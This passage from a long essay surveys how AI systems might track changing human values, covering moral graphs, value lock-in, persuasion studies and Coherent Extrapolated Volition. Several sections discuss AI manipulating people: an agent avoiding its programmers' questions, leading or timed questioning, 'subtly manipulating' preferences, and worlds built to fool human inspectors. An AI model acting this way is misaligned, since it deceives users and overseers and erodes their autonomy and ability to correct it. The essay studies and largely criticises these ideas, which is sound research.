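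A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to in such situations and wrote up the answer as a "values card". The system merged cards that expressed the same value. It then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. They call this network a *moral graph*.

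Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. In the homework case, participants thought it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, since both aim at something like a sense of achievement. They drew no arrow between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family, because moving between them would mean caring about something different.

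This definition partly satisfies both wishes. Values can improve, but only in ways that preserve what mattered in the old ones, as in Clara's refinement of honesty. The definition is less useful to someone like Anna, if she really replaced one value with another.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ignored one small loop and left out about 4% of the conflicts, which they could not resolve. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Under this method, a value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating a low-ranked one. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone appointing experts,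 though it is only one example.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues take the second figure to mean that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That interpretation seems too strong, because someone can accept a vote as fair and still hold the opinion that lost.

The interviews may also change the values they record. One participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence". She objected that she couldn't encourage Muslims or Buddhists in a false religion, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. In the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth" then ranked above it. Someone who wanted to keep her convictions as they were could complain that the chatbot had softened them before anyone voted.

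GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and the researchers had designed them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge this could bias the results. A good test would be to tell the same stories backwards and see whether people still found the characters wiser at the end.

Later work from the same group, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), extends the approach from AI systems to the institutions around them. Kanwal and Tran object that it describes how values at different levels should fit together but gives no mechanism for making them fit.

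### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal, Constructive Alignment, is to let a system promote a person's well-being only within certain limits on how it may change her. They call these limits meta-preferences, but designers would set them, so they may not match the meta-preferences that a given user has. There are five:

- The system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
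- The person must not regret the result too much when she looks back at the end.
- The system may shift her preferences only so far and so fast.
- The system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- When her preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, the system should keep her options open.

The rule about regret uses retrospective endorsement, so on its own it would approve of Colin's cult. The limit on influence is there to prevent that. Write Δ(*t*) for the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran require that

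Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*,

where *B* is a budget for total influence and δ is meant as a speed limit.

As written, though, δ limits how far a person may be from the baseline, not how fast she may move. Suppose *B* is 12, δ is 3 and Marta's concern for Leo would stay at 4 without the system. If the system raises it to 7 overnight and it stays there for four months, the monthly distances are 3, 3, 3 and 3. They add up to 12, so the change passes both tests. If her concern instead grows by 1 a month, the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. They add up to 10, but the last one exceeds δ. The rule therefore allows the sudden change and forbids the gradual one. A limit on how much the distance may grow from one month to the next would fix this.

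The choice of baseline matters more. If Ruth asked for help in staying concerned about poverty, that help would move her away from her baseline and use up the budget, while her drift would use none of it. Kanwal and Tran recognise the related problem that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and they say a system may then have to intervene. They leave open the baseline, the limits and the method of measuring preferences, so for now their framework helps to state the problem but is not a working design.

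### Real change and noise

All these methods require a way to tell whether a person's values have changed at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many dependent children they had, how much they drank and how many years of life they stood to gain. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the cases came up twice in every session.

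On average, participants changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Their values may not have changed, though. If someone holds a steady view but slips 10% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A system that treated each reversal as growth would mistake her errors for changes in her values.

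The researchers sorted the participants by how steady their answers were and how steady the reasoning behind them seemed to be:

| Participants | Answers to repeated cases | Apparent reasoning from session to session |
|---|---|---|
| 147 | Steady | Steady, and increasingly based on the most important factors |
| 49 | Steady | Less steady, but simplifying in a similar way |
| 55 | Unsteady | Steady, with many factors in play |
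| 153 | Unsteady | Unsteady, with large shifts in which factors counted |

AI models each trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. For a model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the last group also tended to get worse over time.

Choices alone don't show whether someone has changed her mind or is tired, so the study recommends asking people for their reasons. This is sensible, but a long enough conversation about someone's reasons can change her values, which is why Armstrong kept his questions short. The study asked lay people about imaginary patients over two weeks, so it can't show how often values change over the decades that worried the nobleman.

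Choices can also change because people get better at pursuing the same end. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone choose badly at first and then improve, while their aim stays fixed. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring that aim and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. These results could therefore help a system infer why the nobleman switched from plots to a cooperative, but not why he stopped caring about the peasants.

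### When the two wishes are equally strong

If Marta's conservative and progressive wishes both have a weight of 3, they cancel out in Armstrong's sum, and her partiality stays at 6 + 3 − 3 = 6. This fully satisfies the conservative wish, so ties are resolved in favor of stability, although nobody chose that rule.

The other approaches settle the tie differently. Under a conditional meta-preference, Marta's partiality stays as it is until she meets the condition, and can then decrease. The moral graph doesn't count how strongly she holds either wish, because it uses other people's votes on whether the change would be wise. If there is no majority, the graph ranks neither value above the other, and the AI model chooses. Under Constructive Alignment, her inner conflict is a reason to keep her options open, perhaps by arranging a few Saturdays with Leo without committing her to more. A system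 that learns only from her choices might treat her alternating between Leo and the other two as noise.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that meta-preferences can't, even in principle, settle such conflicts. They are values too, so people will disagree about them as they do about other values. Appealing to still higher-level preferences either never ends or stops at an arbitrary choice.

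Armstrong acknowledges that some of his choices are arbitrary, such as how strong a meta-preference must be before it can change the procedure itself. He is looking for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one, and hopes such choices won't matter much. They may often not matter, but in Marta's case the rule for breaking ties changes the result. If ties went to growth instead, the weight on her own children would fall from 6 to 3, below Leo's 4, and Leo would get her Saturdays.

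## Value lock-in: when a society's values stop changing

A rule that resolves Marta's ties in favour of stability affects one family, but if hundreds of millions of people used systems with the same rule, it could slow change in their whole society's values. *Value lock-in* is a state in which the values guiding a person, an AI system or a society can change little or not at all. An assistant that scores everything by a user's initial values can lock in one man's values, as in Bob's case, but other people can still argue with him, and he will eventually die. Death has also protected societies from lock-in, because strict parents' children outlive them and meet other people, and a ruler's heirs may allow an idea he banned.

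### Settling on values too early

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Robin Hanson quotes the argument at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can copy software exactly, so an AI system could outlast any machine it runs on.
2. Those in power could give such systems their own goals, and the systems could pursue those goals long after their makers had died.
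3. Values have often changed because societies with different values competed with or conquered one another.
4. If one set of values came to dominate the world, that pressure would disappear.
5. So the values that dominate when such systems arrive could last as long as civilisation does.

This argument holds whether or not the lasting values are good. If Evan Williams is right that every generation has serious moral blind spots, a generation that locked in its values would lock in its blind spots too.

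MacAskill therefore wants people to make as much moral progress as they can before any lock-in. His ideal is a *long reflection*, a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats this as one version of "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that is. He thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. Mill wanted opinions to stay open to challenge for much the same reason.

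### Who protects the reflection

Somebody would have to keep the peace during those centuries. MacAskill thinks certain forms of free speech would be crucial. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a firm from dominating a market. Without such limits, he expects the ideologies that produce the most military power to suppress the rest. People therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the *lock-in paradox*.

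The paradox is milder if a society fixes only the rules of debate and leaves the conclusions open, as a constitution can guarantee elections without choosing the winner. But such rules still favor some values over others. A limit on population disadvantages a culture that values large families, and free speech disadvantages one that thinks some doubts are corrupting. Letting later generations change the rules also allows a determined faction to abolish them, while forbidding changes makes any mistake in them permanent.

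Hanson objects that a power strong enough to limit competition between nations could also impose its own values. He expects competition to make values converge eventually, but thinks central regulators would make them converge much faster. He also doubts that immortal machines would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and old software needs constant alteration.

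These examples show that a long life is not enough to keep values stable. But cities replace all their inhabitants every century, and few try to keep their values fixed. Omohundro and Bostrom expect AI systems to want to preserve their goals, and such a system might be able to compare each copy of itself with the original. Hanson argues more convincingly that a lasting lock-in also requires somebody to take over the world, which he thinks is unlikely without a very sudden increase in AI abilities.

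### Cultures that may already be drifting

Hanson also thinks that leaving values free to change is dangerous. In *Our Big Oops*, a later Overcoming Bias post, he argues that cultures stay *adaptive* (able to survive and reproduce themselves) only if there are many different cultures and the badly adapted ones die out fast enough to keep up with changes in their surroundings and random changes in their norms.

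Three hundred years ago, by his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and their surroundings changed slowly. War, famine and disease were frequent, and when a culture went astray its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite world culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, cultures hardly ever die, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson's most plausible example of the resulting harm is falling fertility. He thinks that the world's population and economy could soon peak and decline, and that innovation could then stop. Insular groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, would eventually take over. (At that rate, 300,000 people would have almost ten billion descendants after three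 centuries.)

Hanson measures drift by survival, so he means something slightly different from value drift in the sense used so far. A society might have fewer children because women have gained choices they had good reasons to want, and a cruel society might be very fertile. MacAskill likewise says that higher fertility or faster growth does not make a society morally superior. Hanson replies that lineages which fail to adapt disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That is a good reason to care about survival as a means, but not a reason to judge a culture's values by whether it survives.

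MacAskill and Hanson both see value in variety. MacAskill favours political experiments and more cultural diversity, which would keep options open. Hanson thinks splitting the world into many insular groups would help, though he expects this to be hard to enforce and to slow innovation.

### Choosing values for people not yet born

Even a society with excellent values might be wrong to pass them on forever. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that learns to decide what all its descendants will value, ruled by people he called "the conditioners". He thought later people would be weaker than that generation, even if they inherited wonderful machines from it, because their ancestors would have already decided how they would use them. Lewis, who believed in an objective morality, compared a teacher who passes it on to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and a teacher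 who merely picks values for the young to a poultry-keeper.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about philosophy and AI, thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Small children have no settled values for their parents to respect, so by Lewis's standard any parent who doubts objective morality becomes a tyrant by teaching a child to share. Carlsmith also separates changing someone's values against her will from influencing who will exist. Suppose a man could create either a person who cares only about paperclips or a person who loves joy, and he chooses the second. She will act on her own reasons, and she is no less free because he hoped she would have them.

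This is a good answer to the complaint about freedom, but future people might hold our values freely and wholeheartedly and still be wrong, because we were wrong. If people already alive came to reject the official values, maintaining the lock-in would also mean stopping them from persuading others, which is much closer to what Lewis feared. And if the conditioners succeeded so completely that nobody ever dissented, there would be nobody to notice a mistake in the values.

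### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

A long reflection looks most attractive if people would end up agreeing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that, even under good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it de dicto, that is, whatever it turned out to be.

People today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these are useful for almost any end. The agreement may break down once technology lets everyone pursue their ends much further. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be featureless bliss with few desires left. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying desires would find it poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse also observe that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so values that are close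 together now may diverge as people reflect more.

Past moral progress gives them only limited hope. It often happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds might never do it if their makers designed them not to complain. AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might not follow the advice. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of reflection, and still buy the present.

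Their main argument starts from the dispute about moral realism. If there is a moral truth, it may well strike most people as alien, and they may not want to act on it or even learn it. If there isn't, people will reflect from different starting points and by different methods, and nothing guarantees that they will reach the same values. Even two people who became the same kind of utilitarian would still have to agree on which experiences are best.

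The comparison with walkers works only if reflection doesn't tend to lead people in a particular direction. If good arguments lead people toward the same views, more reflection should bring them closer together. Forethought also sets a very demanding standard for agreement, because MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that small moral differences could mean losing most of the future's possible value, but much looser agreement would be enough to end torture.

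They place more hope in bargaining. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This kind of bargain is possible only if no group has already locked in its own values, which would be a reason to avoid early lock-in even if reflection never produced agreement.

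### Values that trail behind circumstances

A society's values could also slow down without anyone seizing power. In 2026 Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind published *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which models a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. A point *V* stands for a person's values. Another point, *E*, stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and *M* is the assistant's record of what she values. At each step:

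- conditions move her values by *w*(*E* − *V*), where *w* is the strength of their pull;
- the assistant moves her values by *a*(*M* − *V*), because it keeps treating her as the person in its record;
- the record itself moves by *r*(*V* − *M*), where *r* is the rate at which it updates.

The full model adds the influence of other people and some random variation. Without these, we can easily work out how far behind she falls. Suppose conditions move at a steady speed *v*, and her values and the record have settled into the same speed.

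1. The record moves by *r*(*V* − *M*) per step, and this must equal *v*, so the record is *v*/*r* behind her.
2. Her values move by *w*(*E* − *V*) − *a*(*V* − *M*) per step, and this must also equal *v*.
3. Putting *v*/*r* in place of *V* − *M* gives *w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + *av*/*r*.
4. Dividing by *w* gives the distance by which her values trail behind conditions:

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*r*).

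This is equivalent to the paper's formula, (*a* + *r*)*v*/(*rw*). Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be *v*/*w*, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + *a*/*r*. The table uses the paper's defaults for *w* (0.05) and the speed of change (0.002), and its second row also uses the defaults for *a* and *r*.

| Assistant's pull (*a*) | Updating rate (*r*) | Lag | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
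| 0 | any | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 |

She may not notice the problem. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record no longer matches their values, but that mismatch is *v*/*r*, which doesn't depend on how strongly the assistant pulls. In the third row it is only 0.02. With the paper's default sensitivity, she would still use the assistant 99.8% of the time, even though her values were 120 steps out of date.

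Strictly speaking, this is delay, not lock-in. Her values keep changing as fast as conditions do, and if conditions stopped changing, they would catch up. The model comes closer to lock-in when institutions respond to what people value, so that conditions are pulled back towards people's current values with strength *k*. The speed of change then falls from *v* to *v*/[1 + (*k*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*r*)]. With *k* also at 0.05, conditions change at half their original speed without the assistant's pull, a third with the default assistant, and a seventh when *a* is 0.5.

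The simulations, which usually followed 1,000 people and their assistants for 10,000 steps, confirmed the disadvantage of a strong pull under steady change. After a sudden change, people with strongly pulling assistants took longer to recover, especially when *a* was above 0.25 and *r* was below 0.1. In a smaller simulation with a very large shock, the population recovered quickly when *a* was 0.1, but when *a* was 0.5, people stayed badly adapted and kept relying on their assistants.

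Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero then tried *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant weakens its pull when a person's values are far from those that suit current conditions and strengthens it again as she catches up. After a shock, a fixed pull of 0.8 kept the simulated person at her old values, while the adaptive assistant let her move away from them. But if the assistant's record still updated slowly, the record stayed near the old conditions, and she moved back towards them when the pull returned. Updating the record faster during the shock largely solved this.

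A real assistant could not directly measure how far someone's values were from the ones that suited conditions. Its designers would have to choose an indirect measure, and their choice would influence which changes the assistant encouraged. In the model, an assistant influences values only by pulling them towards its record, but one that helped people learn from their surroundings might also double *w* to 0.1. With the other default settings, the lag would then be 0.04, the same as without the assistant's pull.

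The more basic limitation is that the model measures how well values fit conditions, and a better fit need not be moral progress. In Ruth's rich city, caring about poverty was awkward and brought her nothing. In the model, her growing indifference would count as successful adaptation, and an assistant that kept suggesting the food bank would count as a hindrance. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero acknowledge that the model can't tell adaptive change from harmful change. They mention the erosion of human rights protections, which a strong attachment to past values might guard against.

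### Opinions that come back as evidence

Users and language models may also reinforce each other's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. A user who takes the answer as independent evidence counts her own opinion twice and becomes more confident in it. The model then learns from her increased confidence.

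In their mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one model try to estimate the same quantity. The model gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means counting the other opinion as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain not to settle on the truth, even if everyone keeps collecting unbiased evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. A large population may still stay below the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

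Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round they consulted an "authority" whose knowledge came entirely from them. On every topic, their opinions ended up close to 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same model played everyone, including the authority, and nobody received new evidence, so the result may reflect the model's tendencies more than how people behave.

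The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 real users had with a ChatGPT mirror site over a year, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches to a newer model version covered by the data. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know what caused the drops, and people who write about fewer moral topics have not necessarily changed their values.

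### Learning from nine centuries of change

Even an AI system that keeps up with current values tends to reinforce them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to teach AI systems how values change, using history. They trained 18 language models, two for each century, on texts from 1221 to 2022 to stand in for the people of each period. They then tested whether other models could follow the stand-ins' values from century to century, predict later values, and influence the stand-ins without holding back changes in their values.

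The simplest method retrained a model on each century's preferences in turn. Other methods extended the trend into the future and trained on the result. With one common training technique, the simple method scored 31.7 on prediction, against 31.3 and 30.1 for two kinds of extrapolation. With another technique, the more elaborate extrapolation scored 29.5, against 23.3 for the simple method. The more elaborate extrapolation also scored highest on the test of mutual influence, with 39.0 against 38.6 for the simple method. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts were in English, and the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent.

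The prediction test rewards a model for resembling whatever values came later. If the twentieth century had brought back the slave trade, a model that predicted this would have scored well. Qiu and colleagues chose not to assume which direction progress takes, so their test measures foresight and doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. Jesse Prinz's objection that people call any change that led to their own values "progress" also applies here.

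### Values that developers write down

AI companies also choose values for their models. In an extension of the DeepMind model, a developer's fixed list of values pulls every assistant's record toward it. Suppose that conditions favour +1 for one group and −1 for another, and the developer's values are at 0. With the default settings and a developer's pull of 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet.

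How much room such a list leaves for growth depends partly on how the company wants its models to apply it. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic contrasts rules with judgement. Rules are predictable and easier to check, but they "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt to new ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero think a constitution that favours judgement should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. They describe OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, as a document of the same kind. Such documents set out high-level objectives, prohibitions, rules and ways of resolving conflicts, and describe traits the model should have, such as curiosity, honesty and care.

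Better judgement could lead to something like Clara's refinement of honesty, in which she keeps the value but applies it better. This is different from letting a model replace one of its values, or helping a user replace one of hers. The companies also decide for themselves when to revise the lists. In 2024, Saffron Huang and colleagues tried a method called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public deliberated about the principles. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But unless the developer keeps consulting the public, the people who deliberate in one year still choose for those who use the model later.

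## Extrapolating values with AI: manipulation, consent, pace and reversibility

Developers who list values can include only those they have already thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed instead in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI system work out what people would want if they had developed further, and act on that.

### What the system would extrapolate

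Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. It is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that one. His decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity as a whole, the system would ask what people would want if they:

- knew more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was;
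- thought faster, as when someone finds an easy plan after another week's thought about a clumsy one;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had grown up farther together, since people develop through dealing with others, not alone in a padded cell.

The clause about the people we wished we were deals with meta-preferences. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If it faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

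This builds the progressive wish into the procedure. Another clause takes the conservative wish into account by requiring the system to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated. Before it counts one of Fred's desires, it checks whether he wants that desire to count. But a person's wishes about this may conflict too. Marta wants to be fairer to her stepson, Leo, but also wants to keep putting her own children first. Yudkowsky accepts that uncertainty about what kind of person to become could affect millions of later decisions.

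The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*. Coherence differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky describes three signs that an extrapolation is unreliable. *Spread* means a person's future wishes are hard to predict. *Muddle* means they contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the system should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

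He also wanted the system to give more weight to "no" than to "yes". If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, that may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have. He soon had doubts about including this rule in the first version, because it might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

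The last safeguard is a person, the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Programmers could switch the system off but not steer it. Yudkowsky was unsure whether to include a Last Judge. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A judge from today might likewise reject a good future because it was strange.

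### Predicting a change and causing one

The system was supposed to predict how people would develop without persuading them to develop that way. Yudkowsky thought people should invent their own philosophies, and that the system would harm them by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning.

Suppose a system predicts that after a year's reflection, Marta would want to give Leo as much time as she gives the other two. It could plan her weekends that way now. This would leave her values unchanged, but her weekends would follow values she doesn't yet hold. Or it could lead her through the year of reflection. She would then see the reasons for herself, but her agreement at the end would no longer be a good test of the prediction, because the system could have caused it. Even telling her the prediction might influence her.

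A system that only predicts how Marta's values would change still carries a risk of manipulation, because its designers have to decide which arguments and experiences the imagined Marta will meet, and in what order.

The order in which Marta encounters two arguments can determine how much she ends up caring about Leo. Suppose her concern for him starts at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her sister's argument would raise it to 7, but only if it is already at least 4, because Marta has to care about Leo a little to feel the argument's force. A book arguing that step-parents owe a child little beyond food and shelter would lower it to 2, but only if it is 5 or less when she reads it. Her concern therefore ends at 7 if she hears her sister's argument first and at 2 if she reads the book first.

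She goes to 7 if she hears her sister first and drops to 2 if she reads the book first, and whichever comes second doesn't change her view. She meets the same arguments in both cases and agrees with every change she makes.

### Many idealised selves

Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build intricate machines that bounce light around, for a purpose it cannot explain to the present Carlsmith, who would rather create a world of happy puppies. The being may have discovered something precious or gone badly astray.

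To decide, Carlsmith would need to know which ways of idealising a person are the right ones, and he finds problems with each way of choosing:

- Designers could ignore the person's attitudes and simply supply all the facts. But facts do not settle how to balance conflicting wishes, and people who learn them in a different order may end up with different values.
- They could use the procedure the person favours now. But she may be torn about that as well, or favour one that would trap her in a false belief.
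- They could use the procedure she would favour once idealised. But then a procedure only has to produce people who approve of it, and brainwashing can do that.

Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. His possible selves can agree in rejecting some things, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats. Beyond that, he treats them as advisers and thinks he has to choose for himself which of them to trust. If he is right, an AI system that announced Marta's "true" values would be reporting the advice of one possible Marta among many.

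There may be a more modest way to rank procedures. The philosopher David Enoch argued that repairing a watch makes sense only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. He asked why anyone should improve a person's desires before relying on them, if those desires are what make things good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that her desires carry authority when she has an accurate idea of what she is choosing. For example, a careful taster cleans her palate between ice creams to taste each one accurately, even though the best flavour for her is just the one she likes most.

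By this standard, ten Saturdays with Leo are a better guide for Marta than a month of lectures without sleep, because they show her what spending time with him is like. But the standard does not help her choose between two equally informative procedures that lead to different values. Sobel also writes about what is good for the person with the desires, while what Marta owes Leo depends partly on what is good for Leo.

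### Siren worlds

A search for the most convincing result can find a terrible one. In the 2014 post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong imagines an evil AI system that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. Any world the inspectors approve comes into being. The system would design a *siren world*, one that looks wonderful and hides its suffering where no inspector will look. Whenever the inspectors had a doubt, they would find something that resolved it and seemed to teach them more about their own values.

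Armstrong then considers the case without the evil system. If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches all possible worlds for the one that inspectors like best may find one. They may also find a *marketing world*, which conceals no evil but where so much effort goes into seeming good that the world probably isn't good. For example, its people might spend all day announcing their happiness in case someone is watching, which really happy people don't do.

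The same can happen when a system searches for ways to change someone's values. Suppose that one in every million possible sequences of conversations would lead Marta to terrible values, and that she would find those values more convincing than anything an honest sequence could offer. If a system tries 1,000 random sequences and keeps the most convincing, it has about a 0.1% chance of choosing one that leads her to terrible values. The chance rises to 63% if it tries a million, and to over 99.99% if it tries ten million.

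Armstrong suggests settling for an acceptable world, such as the first that passes inspection, instead of the most attractive one. Another option is to compare only the outcomes of a few real decisions. A smaller search is more likely to miss something excellent, and it is safe only if nobody has already selected the options for their power to win approval. A company may have done this unintentionally if it trained its assistant on users' ratings.

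### Influencing the answers

A system that learns values by asking people can gain by influencing what they say. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it foresees that they will say "cake".

- If it asks, it will value only cakes and will bake one, for a score of 1.
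- If it does not ask, it stays undecided and kills three people, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

So it does not ask. If it could bake three cakes but kill only one person, it would ask, even at some loss, to get the answer it wanted.

An agent that talks to people could also use subtler methods, such as questioning them when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, or asking leading questions.

Armstrong's remedy resembles a rule of probability. A person who can foresee that new evidence will make her more confident of something should be more confident of it already. In the same way, no action should let the agent predictably shift its estimate of which values are correct. Write P(C(*u*)) for its present probability that *u* is the correct set of values, and E for the average over what might happen. Then for every action *a*,

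E(P(C(*u*) | *a*)) = P(C(*u*)).

The programmers' answer can still move the estimate from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, as long as the agent considered both equally likely. But if Marta's assistant knows beforehand that a leading question will make her say yes, her "yes" must not change its estimate. Armstrong adds that the rule has to hold given any further fact, or the agent will still avoid learning some facts, such as that the right option is the harder one.

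This rule removes one motive for manipulation. It does not stop an assistant from changing Marta as a side effect of years of conversation.

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong also considers influencing people deliberately. He observes that people tend to reject values that someone else presents to them as their own. If a machine told Marta what she really preferred, she would probably disagree even if the machine was right. He suggests involving people in working out their values so that they accept the result more easily. He adds that if designers were confident the result was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" people's preferences towards it.

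A commenter asked why the system should not simply let people object and change the result. They might learn that acting on whims did not serve them well, but if they discovered the manipulation, they would rebel more and trust the system less.

The commenter seems right. Marta's "no" may be stubbornness, but it may also be the only sign that the system has misunderstood her. Steering her towards agreement would remove the "no" in either case. Armstrong's condition that the designers already be confident offers little protection, because her unmanipulated agreement is one of the main things that should make them confident.

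### How far AI systems already move people

Recent experiments show that a short conversation with AI can change people's opinions, but most of the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with language models for an average of nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than a fixed message written by AI, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

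*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. Immediately after a conversation, AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points and human persuaders by 7.3. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI also persuaded people to give more real money to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

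AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2024 experiment in which short dialogues with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment on moral judgments, which are closer to values than opinions about policy are. On a nine-point scale, 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager's decision to promote a relative who had performed badly. When a chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. The average for acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed at about 5.4.

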